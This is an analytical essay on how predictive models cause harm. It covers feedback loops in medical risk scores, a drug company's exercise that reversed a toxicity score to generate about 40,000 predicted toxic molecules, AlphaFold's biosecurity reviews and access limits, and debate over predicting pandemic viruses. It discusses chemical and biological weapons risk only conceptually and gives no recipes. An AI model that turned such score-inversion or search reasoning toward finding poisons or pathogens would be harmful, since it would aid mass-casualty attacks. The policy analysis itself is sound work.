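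Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model predicts that each of 100 patients has a 60% chance of a collapse in blood pressure, and that 60 of them would collapse without treatment. Doctors treat all 100, and only 15 collapse. Acting on the warnings has prevented 45 collapses, but 85 of the 100 alerts look false, so a hospital that judges the model by its accuracy might switch it off.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this effect may help explain findings like Wong and colleagues' poor results for Epic's sepsis model. Alerts that prevented sepsis would have made the model look worse than it was. Prevention probably isn't the whole explanation, because Kamran and colleagues found that the model ranked patients barely better than chance before doctors had ordered a blood culture. But accuracy figures alone can't show how many cases the alerts prevented.

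### What happens when an institution retrains its model?

When a model's accuracy falls, developers usually retrain it on recent data. In the blood pressure example, the retrained model would give similar patients a 15% chance of collapse. If alerts require a 50% chance, the warnings stop, doctors no longer treat these patients early, and 60 in 100 collapse again.

Retraining can also make a harmful prediction more extreme. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model used to decide who may receive ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Doctors withhold it from anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model, trained on old records, predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. For the next five years, such patients don't get ECMO and die. The retrained model then predicts 0%. ECMO may have improved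 enough by then to save some of them, but the hospital's data can't show this because none of them received it.

Perdomo and colleagues provide a general theory of these loops. Let $\theta$ be a model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training. Let $z$ be one case, made up of a person's features and their outcome, and let the loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measure how wrong the model is about that case. In ordinary machine learning, the cases come from a fixed distribution, but here they come from $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, the distribution that arises when an institution uses the model with parameters $\theta$. Using the model can change both features and outcomes. For example, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a family that buys more books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict a student's success.

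The model's average loss on the cases it helps to create is its performative risk:

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over cases drawn from the distribution. A performatively optimal model, $\theta_{PO}$, has the lowest performative risk of all models. A performatively stable model, $\theta_{PS}$, has the lowest loss on the cases that arise from its own use:

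$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta), \qquad \theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

Here $\arg\min_\theta$ means the $\theta$ that makes the expression after it smallest. If an institution retrains a stable model on new data, it gets the same model back.

An invented exam, adapted from Perdomo and colleagues' example of a biased coin, shows the difference. Without predictions, half of the pupils have a 70% chance of passing and the other half 30%. Hearing a prediction moves a pupil's chance by a fifth of the gap between the prediction and 50%. If a model predicts 70% for the stronger pupils, 74% of them pass. If it is then retrained to predict 74%, 74.8% pass. Repeated retraining leads to a stable model, which predicts 75% for the stronger pupils and 25% for the weaker ones, and these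 predictions match the results.

The optimal model, meaning the one with the smallest average squared error, predicts pass rates of about 83% and 17% for the two groups, while the actual rates are 77% and 23%. Its predictions are wrong for both groups, but they make the pupils' results more predictable, which reduces the average error by more than the wrong predictions add. The weaker pupils do best with no model at all.

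Retraining settles down if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the distribution of cases can move when the parameters change by one unit. The strong convexity $\gamma$ is the minimum upward curvature of the loss as the parameters change. If $\gamma$ is large, a small change in the data can't move the best model far. The smoothness $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the case or the parameters change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If this ratio is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold. If people respond too strongly to the model, or the loss lacks these properties, retraining may never reach a stable model.

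Institutions often break the condition by acting on a cut-off, since a tiny change in a score can then change what happens. Suppose an accident never happens if its forecast risk is above 50%, because everyone takes precautions, but always happens otherwise, because nobody does. If the model is retrained on the latest result each time, its forecast alternates between 0% and 100% forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that randomising among successive models solves this problem however people respond. This requires a training method whose regret, meaning its total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight, grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$. On average, no single model could then beat the mixture by more than $\text{Regret}_T/T$, which shrinks towards zero. In the accident example, almost all of the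 models end up with forecasts close to 50%.

Randomising also avoids a computational problem. Farina and Perdomo's *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding a single stable model can be intractable when people respond strongly. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), they later reduced the number of models an institution must try out, which matters when each trial affects real people.

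A stable model can still be deadly. If the invented hospital retrains its model, the new one gives group B a 10% chance of survival. Doctors still don't treat group B, and 10% survive. The model is now stable and calibrated, with an AUC of 0.85. Even its squared error for group B has fallen, from 0.24 to 0.09, because outcomes are easier to predict when 90% die than when 60% do. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data they produce don't contradict them.

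*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that Perdomo and colleagues compare models with one another but never with having no model, so their framework can't define the effect of introducing one. The counterfactual test requires the comparison with having no model.

### How much can a predictor change?

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative, widely published economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, replied in 1954 that some forecast will still come true if the outcome varies continuously with the announced forecast. There may be several forecasts that would each come true if announced, and the same difficulty arises with superhuman predictors.

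Morgenstern's point about authority and reach also explains why the same prediction can be harmless from one source and dangerous from another. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure this influence as

$$P = \max_{f}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d\big(x_i,\,x_i^{f}\big).$$

Here $n$ is the number of people who deal with a firm, and $f$ is any change the firm could make to its predictions. $x_i$ is person $i$'s current data, such as what they watch or buy, and $x_i^{f}$ is what that data would be after change $f$. The expected distance between the two is $d$. Performative power $P$ is therefore the largest average change in people's data that the firm could cause.

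A firm with no power to change people's behaviour can only learn what they are like. A firm with a lot of this power can also steer them towards behaviour that is easier to predict or more profitable. In Hardt and colleagues' simple market model, monopoly and personalised predictions increase this power, while competition reduces it, to zero if two firms offer perfect substitutes. By the same reasoning, a mistaken credit score should do less harm if only one lender uses it than if every lender does, because the borrower can go elsewhere.

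Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured the performative power of online search with a browser extension that randomly rearranged people's results. Consistently moving the top result down could change its traffic by as much as 66%. In a thought experiment, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner assume that a shopping site gets 80% of its search visitors from Google, and that 70% of those come while it ranks first or second. Google could then influence about 30% of the site's search traffic. Performative power measures only how much people change, so a high value can also result from a good warning that reaches many people.

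### How can institutions prevent this harm, and at what cost?

The most direct remedy is to test what happens when people use the model. In a cluster-randomised trial, organisers randomly choose which doctors, wards or hospitals receive the predictions and compare patients' outcomes between the groups with and without them. In the invented hospital, such a trial would have shown 45% survival with the model and 60% without it.

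Balcarcel and colleagues warn that these trials are often expensive, hard to organise or unethical. They can also take years. By then, patients and treatments may have changed, and the model may need retraining and another trial. Results from one hospital may not apply to another.

Researchers who rely on ordinary records instead need to know what doctors did with the predictions. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) separates three steps: whether a recommendation entered the decision, how the doctor responded, and whether the patient received the intended treatment. If a hospital records only when it installed the software, researchers can't tell whether the model was useless or doctors ignored it.

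Another approach is to predict each patient's outcome under each treatment. For group B, such a model would predict 40% survival with treatment and 10% without it, so doctors could see that treatment helps these patients despite their poor outlook. But developers can't estimate survival without treatment from the hospital's old records, because doctors had treated everyone. They need large randomised trials of the treatment, with detailed information about patients, or records that include every important reason doctors treated some people and not others. If doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients and the records don't show how sick they were, the drug will look worse than it is. Balcarcel and colleagues add that the extra computation can make such models hard to use at the bedside.

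Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) argue in *Precision psychiatry* that it is an overstatement to say any non-causal prediction model may be futile or actively harmful, since such models aim to estimate risk, not the effect of an intervention. Their objection is persuasive where high-risk patients get more help and also benefit most from it, as with cholesterol-lowering drugs. It is much weaker where a prediction of a poor outcome leads doctors to withhold care, because that decision depends on a treatment effect the model never estimated.

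Hospitals can also monitor deaths, recoveries and changes in treatment instead of accuracy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses mainly on predictive performance, which would not reveal the deaths in group B. Monitoring outcomes is cheaper than a trial, but it detects harm only after patients have suffered it. It also requires hospitals to follow each group of patients and record their treatment, and a new drug or another policy change can hide or mimic the model's effect. Small harms are hard to detect. If survival in group B had fallen from 40 to 35 in 100, the difference could easily have been due to chance.

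## Does adding a search turn a toxicity predictor into a weapon-design tool?

Hospitals, courts and welfare offices use scores to rank people, while other predictive models rank things that may not exist yet, such as molecules nobody has made. Drug companies use models that predict toxicity to drop dangerous candidates early, but the same predictions could help someone find a poison. How much they could help depends on how much a good score improves a search, which is easier to see with a harmless example.

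### Why does a good score help a search?

Suppose a music publisher has a program that strings notes together at random, and 1 in 100,000 of its melodies is good. The publisher runs 10 million melodies through a predictive model that labels each one good or bad, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%.

| | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kept | 90 | 10,000 | 10,090 |
| Discarded | 10 | 9,989,900 | 9,989,910 |
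| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

The share of good melodies rises from 0.001% to about 0.9%, almost 900-fold, yet 99% of what the publisher keeps is still bad.

Someone then has to listen to the melodies. Without the model, the publisher would have to hear about 100,000 to find each good one, which at a minute per melody is nearly ten months of full-time work. With the model, it takes about 112 melodies, or less than two hours. But if judging each melody required hiring an orchestra for a day, finding a good one would still take 112 days of orchestra time. A filter whose selections are 99% wrong is very useful if they can be checked quickly and cheaply, but much less so otherwise.

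If good items are rare, the filter multiplies their share by roughly

$$\frac{s}{1-c},$$

where $s$ is sensitivity and $c$ is specificity. Small gains in specificity therefore matter a great deal. Raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% would only increase the improvement from almost 900-fold to almost 1,000-fold, but raising specificity from 99.9% to 99.99% would increase it to more than 8,000-fold.

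A generator can also use the score while it works. It changes a few notes in the best melodies so far, keeps the changes that raise the score, and repeats. This can reach melodies that random composition would almost never produce. But because the search selects only by score, it also favors melodies the model overrates, so the highest scores in a long search are often the least trustworthy. For example, if the model overrates melodies that repeat a single note, the search will find many of them.

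A model that ranks molecules by toxicity can help someone search for toxic ones as well as safe ones, because the ranking can be used in either direction. Giving Compass, a site for charitable donors, carried the argument that any system good enough to identify safe drugs will also be good at identifying very dangerous ones. That is right about separating the two groups, but the model might still rank the dangerous drugs almost at random, which would make it little help in finding the worst of them.

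### What did the drug company do?

In 2020, the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug company in North Carolina, to speak, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* explains that Switzerland started the series in 2014 to track how advances in chemistry and biology affect the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons. The organisers asked the company how someone could misuse AI for drug discovery. The company's researchers later wrote that they had never considered this.

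The company had a program that proposed new molecules and used predictive models to score them. Predicted toxicity normally counted against a molecule, but as a thought exercise, the researchers made it count in a molecule's favour. In under six hours, the program produced about 40,000 candidates that scored above their cut-off. Some were known chemical weapons, and the models rated many others as more toxic than those. Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, and his colleagues Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi described the exercise in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022.

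Urbina told Scientific American that the run "wasn't any different from something we had done before". He and Ekins wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line, and decided not to narrow the list any further. Ekins confirms in *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, a reply to critics, that the team didn't make or test any of the molecules. They also didn't examine whether anyone could make the new ones.

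The 40,000 are therefore computer predictions above a cut-off, and the number depends on where the researchers set the cut-off and how long they ran the program. It doesn't measure how many of the molecules are dangerous. Estimating that would require knowing how common extreme toxicity is among the molecules the program proposes and how often the score is wrong about them, which the researchers couldn't measure without laboratory tests.

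Ekins regards the reappearance of known weapons as validation, and it does show that the search could reach some extremely toxic molecules. But a few confirmed cases among 40,000 can't show what share of the rest are false positives. The most striking claim is about the molecules with the most extreme scores, and a search for extreme scores tends to select molecules that the model has scored wrongly.

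General results on toxicity prediction don't settle the question, because a model that is excellent for routine safety checks can be a weak guide to something very rare. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by an expert group at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty against these weapons, cites models that averaged 87% balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on nine standard toxicity tests. That was better than the 81% reproducibility of the animal tests themselves. But if sensitivity and specificity were both 87%, filtering with such a model would make a rare property less than seven times as common among the remaining candidates, compared with almost 900 times for the imaginary melody model.

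### How did the press report it?

Many reports presented the predictions as facts. Tech Brew's *Drug-discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* described the program as "spitting out deadly designs", though it noted that nobody had made the compounds. The introduction to the podcast *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use* (Patja, Sewell and colleagues, 2022) went further, saying that the model could design thousands of new biochemical weapons at least as toxic as one of the deadliest known. But nobody had measured how toxic the new molecules were, and making a weapon takes much more than a toxic molecule.

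The researchers bear some responsibility for this. They wrote that they had turned their model into a "generator of likely deadly molecules", a phrase to which Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* responds, "Well, maybe." The experiment couldn't show that the molecules were likely to be deadly. Sciencebase's *Whoops! AI might have invented 40000 new toxic nerve agents…but probably not* was more careful despite its headline, and pointed out that the software could be wrong and that possibly none of the compounds were toxic.

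*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computer methods for designing cancer drugs, gives the most accurate short description of the result. The exercise showed how easily someone could redirect a drug-design program and how many candidates it would then produce, but not that those candidates were toxic. The review argues that the hazard comes from how easy the redirection is, whether or not these particular molecules are toxic. But the hazard also depends on how many of the predictions are correct. If nearly all of them were false, redirecting the program would be just as easy but much less dangerous.

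### Did the danger come from the generator or the predictor?

The exercise harmed nobody, so the counterfactual test can only show how much of the result would have remained without each part of the system.

| Missing part | What would have been left |
|---|---|
| The predictor | New molecules, with no indication of which might be toxic |
| The generator | Toxicity scores for whatever molecules a user already had |
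| The researchers' decision to reverse the score | An ordinary search for medicines |

This particular list required both models and the human decision, but the predictor would have been harder to replace than the generator. Candidates can come from many sources, though the search would have been narrower without the generator. Without the predictor's scores, the search could not have been directed toward toxicity. Alex MacKerell, a drug-design researcher who wasn't involved, told Scientific American that the neural network in such programs in effect gives directions to a destination, the biological activity that the researchers want.

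The OPCW's expert group treats prediction as a risk even without a generator. Its report warns that people could repurpose models that screen medicines for toxicity to identify harmful chemicals, and that publicly available tools for predicting chemical properties reduce the knowledge and resources needed to do so. The group presents this as a possibility and doesn't describe an actual case.

Descriptions of the system differ. The US National Academies report *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes the work as using a predictive model to generate chemicals, while the researchers themselves and *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* call the system a generative model. Predictive models guided a generator, so each label leaves out half of the system. The choice of label matters for regulation. A rule that applied only to software that produces new molecules would miss the predictive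 models, which are harder to replace, but a rule that applied to every toxicity predictor would cover a great deal of routine safety work.

The case also shows that a model is not necessarily harmless just because it only returns a number. The toxicity model would have given the same molecule the same score before and after the reversal.

### Is finding a molecule the hard part?

Critics of the paper mostly accept that the reversal was easy. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, calls the paper "trivial genius", because anyone who designs drugs by computer already knew that a score can be maximized as well as minimized. He thinks an AI-designed chemical is very unlikely ever to pose more than a theoretical threat.

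His first reason is that toxicity is only one of many things a weapon needs. Someone also has to make the chemical in quantity at a tolerable cost, keep it stable, handle it without being killed and deliver it to its victims. The models behind the 40,000 predictions did not address these problems. Many drug candidates fail after a promising prediction because nobody can make them cheaply or because they behave differently in the body than predicted. The National Academies note that a useful small molecule has to meet many requirements at once, and that generative models can't yet satisfy an arbitrary number of them.

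Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past programmes have repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice. Because this evidence comes from real attempts, it is more persuasive than a general argument that chemistry is hard.

Von Csefalvay's other reason is that nobody needs a new chemical weapon, because the existing ones are lethal enough. Syria's recent history supports him. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013, and inspectors verified the destruction of its declared stockpile the following year, but Bashar al-Assad's government went on using chemical weapons, as Koblentz (2026) recounts in *Chemical Security Is National Security*. Assad had a state programme and the will to use it, so a list of new candidates would have added little.

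A prediction is of little use to someone who can't make, handle and deliver a new chemical, and anyone who can could probably use a known one instead. This greatly weakens the argument that the predictor makes harm more likely. The danger is greatest from a group with real laboratory skills and some reason to want a new chemical. Von Csefalvay concedes that certain new properties would interest such a group, but thinks the models of 2022 didn't help to find them.

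Ekins and his coauthors agree with part of this. Ekins calls the work "incredibly preliminary" and says its purpose was to raise the issue, since other companies or individuals with the same tools might not stop where his team did. But the team thought production was less of an obstacle than their critics do. They wrote in the paper, as quoted by Tech Brew, that making a molecule is "not necessarily a very big step" and that commercial production is poorly regulated. Their experiment provides no evidence for this, because they never looked at whether anyone could make the new molecules. They also acknowledged that a user would still need some expertise in chemistry or toxicology.

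Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told Scientific American that producing many candidates quickly could still speed up a weapons programme. A filter would save most of the work if the remaining candidates could be checked quickly, but a much smaller share if most of the work came after filtering.

AI's record in medicine is a fair guide to how far predictions alone can get. Asimov Press argued that if AI hadn't produced miracle cures by itself, it probably wouldn't produce apocalyptic poisons either, at least in the near term. AI has since become more useful to drug developers. According to the OPCW, it has shortened the early stages of some projects to two or three years, and several AI-designed candidates have reached the second of the usual three phases of clinical trials. These projects still needed companies with laboratories, staff and money, and most of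 their time after the first predictions went into making and testing drug candidates.

That could change if other software takes over more of the laboratory work. OPCW's experts report that automated laboratories are still most common in advanced research but are becoming easier to buy and operate remotely, and may reduce the need for hands-on skill. The sceptics' argument depends on that skill remaining scarce. If it stopped being scarce, good predictions would become more dangerous even if the models never improved.

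### What have companies, journals and governments done since?

Ekins wrote in 2022 that the company had not licensed the software to anyone and would never share the molecules, although people had emailed to ask for them. He and his colleagues proposed that other companies also control access to their models, for example with waiting lists that require users to prove their credentials, or with an interface that limits what users can request. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the paper should act as a "wake-up call" to people who use AI to discover drugs. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues returned to the subject that July in a letter, *A teachable moment for dual-use* (2022), and in 2023 they published ten recommendations, including ethics training for computing students, keeping a person involved in the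 process, stating in scientific papers how the work could be misused, and regulating software.

Von Csefalvay objects that such measures would slow down honest scientists without stopping a determined state or a well-funded group. Ekins gives this objection some support when he stresses that his team used data and software that anyone could get. That availability makes the warning more important, but it also means that one company's restrictions can't achieve much. They might still deter casual or impulsive misuse, which takes little effort to prevent. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought regulation premature until someone shows that the technology could readily lead to a weapon. Nobody could responsibly run that experiment, so regulators would have to rely on indirect evidence even if they waited.

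The authors left out some details, and the Swiss institute behind the conference approved the text before they submitted it to the journal. Editors and reviewers then removed more. Publication took five months, and the journal accidentally released the paper before telling the authors. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, a 2023 paper about an AI system that plans and carries out experiments, included a brief study of the system's potential for misuse. Ekins and his colleagues had recommended this kind of disclosure, but one example doesn't show that it has become normal.

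Within months of the paper's publication, Ekins had briefed the White House and the Australia Group, a group of countries that coordinates export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. The OPCW was already following AI before the paper, and discussed it at a workshop in Brazil in 2017. Its scientific advisers held a two-day workshop on AI in chemistry in June 2022, and in 2023 they recommended monitoring AI closely. In April 2024, the OPCW met experts from companies including IBM and Google DeepMind, according to the AiXist Consortium (2025), a group of non-governmental organisations concerned with AI. A conference in Morocco that October drew 190 participants from 46 member states.

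OPCW then set up the group of 15 experts that wrote the 2026 report. The experts recommend that OPCW keep a list of companies that sell AI tools for chemistry, with special attention to tools that anyone can use without verification, and warn those companies about the risks. They also want OPCW to work with journals and AI developers, and to draw up warning signs of misuse for national authorities to look for. These recommendations don't oblige any company to check its users.

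The experts also want the OPCW to explore predictive models for its own work. If inspectors could estimate a chemical's properties before anyone used it, they could prepare detectors and protective equipment. This benefit comes from the same scores that caused the alarm, so a blanket restriction on toxicity prediction would sacrifice it. Defenders may also end up holding lists much like the one Ekins refuses to share, which they would have to keep secure.

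Ekins has become less sure about the exercise. In later slides, he says publishing the work increased discussion of misuse, but asks whether it should have been done at all. The slides recommend that researchers weigh the risks before they start. He also worries that people could use restrictions on AI as part of a broader attack on science.

The OPCW may have trouble acting on its experts' advice. The United States, which helped pay for the expert group, has since halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. Koblentz warned in October 2026 that the halt puts critical work at risk.

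## Do predictions about proteins and pathogens create a biological risk?

A toxicity score estimates the property that makes a chemical dangerous. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, the best-known predictive model in biology, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, which is much further removed from harm. Other models forecast traits of whole pathogens, such as which variants of a virus will evade people's immunity. These forecasts are closer to information that could be dangerous in itself.

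### What does AlphaFold predict?

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein can bind to. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts it from the order of the amino acids in minutes or hours, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*. DeepMind trained it on structures that laboratories had already found. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 dominated a blind contest that compared predictions with unreleased structures. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and possible drugs.

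Biologists mostly use the predictions to decide which experiments to do. For example, a team at Oxford used AlphaFold to help determine the full structure of a malaria parasite protein, which showed where protective antibodies attach to it. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, vaccine researchers had to guess the shape of the virus's main surface protein for six weeks. The National Academies estimate that software could now accurately predict the shape of a similar protein within hours.

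A protein's shape is a poor guide to how a pathogen spreads or how ill it makes people. The same virus, with identical proteins, can kill one person and barely affect another. The National Academies explain that these traits usually depend on several parts of the pathogen, how those parts interact with the host, and the environment. The traits can also change as the pathogen evolves.

AlphaFold succeeded partly because predicting a protein's structure is much simpler than predicting how well a pathogen spreads. Biologists had measured protein structures in laboratories for decades, so the model had a large set of correct answers to learn from. Nobody has a comparable set for pathogen spread. AlphaFold also hasn't fully solved protein structure, since many proteins change shape as they work and researchers still struggle to predict those changes.

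### How did DeepMind judge the risk?

Before releasing AlphaFold 2 in 2021, DeepMind consulted more than 30 experts in biology, biosecurity, human rights and other fields. Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues report in *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (2022) that these discussions made it clearer that the model would not make it "meaningfully easier" to cause harm with proteins, because so many practical barriers remained. Many of the experts wanted free and wide access. DeepMind published the code and, with a European research institute, opened a public database that grew to more than 200 million predicted structures, compared with about 200,000 that laboratories had determined.

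For AlphaFold 3, the number of experts consulted rose to more than 50. Griffin, Howard and colleagues (2024), in *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, concluded that the model did not materially increase risk compared with other easily available structure predictors. They stressed that AlphaFold is not a tool for designing new proteins. John Jumper, one of its creators, told Fortune (2024) that its benefits far outweighed any added risk of bioweapons.

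That conclusion is probably right for a structure predictor, although DeepMind was judging its own product. One weakness is that DeepMind compared AlphaFold 3 with other available tools, some of which existed because it had published AlphaFold 2, so the company had helped to raise its own baseline. Each model in a series can add little to the one before, even if the last is far more capable than the first. Griffin and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem when they call for evaluations of whole suites of biotechnologies rather than single ones.

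DeepMind also tried out a safeguard with AlphaFold 3. Scientists could at first use the model only through a website, which blocked requests involving a small number of viral proteins. DeepMind said it would try to minimise false positives, but the National Academies heard that the filter had blocked expert researchers working on an mpox vaccine, who took several weeks to get access. Legitimate researchers study dangerous viruses far more often than attackers do, so a filter that blocks requests based only on which virus they involve will mostly block legitimate research.

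### Which restrictions were about safety?

DeepMind also had a commercial reason to limit access to AlphaFold 3, because its sister company Isomorphic Labs uses the model to develop drugs. DeepMind initially defended website-only access as a balance between helping research and protecting commercial interests, according to a report in *Nature* excerpted by Human Progress. Scientists objected that they couldn't reproduce the results, and in November 2024 DeepMind released the code for non-commercial use and the trained model to academics who asked for it.

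The two motives are easier to tell apart if one looks at whom each restriction stopped.

| Restriction | Whom it stopped | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking some viral proteins on the AlphaFold 3 website | Anyone studying those proteins | Safety |
| No download of AlphaFold 3 at launch | Everyone outside the companies | Mainly commercial |
| No commercial use of AlphaFold 3 | Drug companies | Commercial |
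| Withholding parts of AlphaMissense | Anyone wanting the complete model | Safety |

AlphaMissense, a 2023 DeepMind model that helps researchers understand rare genetic diseases, is as purely predictive as AlphaFold. Yet DeepMind withheld parts of it to "prevent use in potentially unsafe applications", according to the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology. The society argues that DeepMind didn't follow this precedent with AlphaFold 3, because it had at least published AlphaMissense's code. DeepMind at first didn't let people run AlphaFold 3 on their own computers, but it changed course within months after objections from scientists who wanted to check the model's results. Those objections would have been a poor reason to change course if DeepMind had imposed the restriction mainly for safety.

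Restrictions of either kind tend not to last. In October 2025, a group led by Mohammed AlQuraishi at Columbia University released OpenFold3, a reconstruction of AlphaFold 3. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* describes it as open to everyone, including companies. Isomorphic announced a more powerful drug-discovery system in February 2026 but has not released it. DeepMind has since broken up the AlphaFold team, but the database and website remain available.

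In July 2026, DeepMind and Isomorphic published a joint plan for preventing, detecting and responding to biological threats. *Our approach to bioresilience* (Google DeepMind, 2026) lists more than 15 partnerships with governments, researchers and biosecurity organisations over the previous year. The companies promise trusted researchers access to their latest systems for designing vaccines and other countermeasures, and Isomorphic has set up a unit to look for treatments during outbreaks. The plan presents AlphaFold as a means of defence, and the safety tests it describes are for general models such as Gemini. In Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, Helen King, who oversees responsibility at DeepMind, said the company's models had not yet reached the level of biological ability at which it would refuse to launch them without adequate safeguards.

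Structure predictors have become parts of tools that design new proteins, including candidate vaccines and antibodies. DeepMind is right that AlphaFold is not itself a design tool, but its description leaves out this use.

### What can models forecast about pathogens?

A trait predictor takes a pathogen's genetic sequence, or a change to it, and estimates how the pathogen would behave. A model of immune escape, for instance, estimates whether antibodies from earlier infections or vaccinations would still recognise a changed virus. It doesn't produce a virus, and it may not predict whether the changed virus would spread or cause serious illness.

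Vaccine makers often have to choose a target months before anyone receives the vaccine. Such forecasts could help them prepare for variants that are likely to escape immunity instead of those that are common today. Public health laboratories collect many more sequences than they can study closely, and they can use scores to decide which to examine first. A false positive then leads only to an unnecessary test. The National Academies expect AI to help laboratories monitor genetic data continuously and notice unusual patterns early. They also note that researchers can already forecast some of these traits without AI, so banning the models would not prevent those forecasts.

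Forecasts about a virus that is already circulating probably add little danger, because a variant that can escape immunity may well appear on its own. A reliable prediction that an unknown animal virus could start a pandemic would probably add more. Without the research, perhaps nobody would learn this until the virus infected people, and most animal viruses never do.

### Could knowing be dangerous in itself?

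An information hazard is true information that could help someone do harm. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that information is increasingly a bigger security concern in biology than physical materials, and that existing rules handle it badly. They recommend that scientists consider the hazard before starting the work, ask how much the result would help good and bad actors, and publish in the way that most favours the good ones.

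In testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Kevin Esvelt, a biotechnologist at MIT, argued that any virus capable of causing another pandemic is a weapon of mass destruction (*Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction*, 2021). He estimated that thousands of people have the skills to misuse such a virus. In his view, their main obstacle is not knowing which virus to choose, so a scientist who credibly identified one, even to protect people from it, would remove that obstacle for all of them.

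The argument depends on the word "credibly". Esvelt says millions of viruses exist in nature and probably only a few hundred could cause a pandemic. Suppose a model screened 3 million viruses, 300 of them dangerous, with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. It would flag 270 of the dangerous ones and about 30,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged viruses would be dangerous. That list would be useless for threatening a government and nearly useless to a vaccine maker.

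Esvelt therefore didn't see software as the main danger. He told the committee that it can help predict whether a virus might infect people, but that infecting people is not enough to cause a pandemic, and only laboratory experiments would convince the world that a virus could cause one. He wanted governments to stop funding these experiments, which he compared to nuclear tests and estimated to be much less than 1% of virology. He would have spent the money on early warning systems, and he made the same argument to the Senate in 2022.

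Higher accuracy could change this. If the imaginary model's specificity rose to 99.999%, it would flag about 30 harmless viruses alongside the 270 dangerous ones, and nine out of ten warnings would be right. The predictions would then replace much of the experimental work, and the list of scores would itself be a hazard. But people could only learn that the model was this accurate by comparing many of its predictions with laboratory results, so for now, a government that limits the experiments also limits how far anyone can trust the model.

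### What did the virus hunters reply?

Scientists who search for unknown viruses in wildlife believe finding a dangerous one early would save lives. Vaccine developers could start work before the first human case, and local authorities could keep people away from the animals that carry it. USAID, the American foreign aid agency, called its own programme "a critical next step" in dealing with diseases that pass from animals to people.

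Esvelt doubts both benefits. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in less than two days, so he thinks advance knowledge would save hardly any time unless governments were willing to infect volunteers with viruses that may never reach people. Some virologists also say there are too many viruses for anyone to identify the one that will cause the next pandemic. By 2021, scientists had spent well over $100 million on the search without finding what Esvelt considered a truly credible threat. He used this to argue that terrorists couldn't find one on their own. The lack of a find also suggests that the search had not yet produced the benefit its supporters promised or the danger he feared.

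Esvelt asked the committee to imagine that prediction worked perfectly and prevented every natural pandemic, which he estimated at about one every 20 years. He asked whether that would be worth giving thousands of people the power to release dozens of pandemic viruses. The answer depends on how many of them would want to release one. Griffin and colleagues note that deliberate biological attacks have been extremely rare since the treaty against biological weapons took effect in 1975, whereas COVID-19 alone caused an estimated 27 million excess deaths. But Esvelt is concerned about extremists and disturbed individuals, and if thousands of people were capable of an attack, it would matter if even a tiny share were willing to carry one out.

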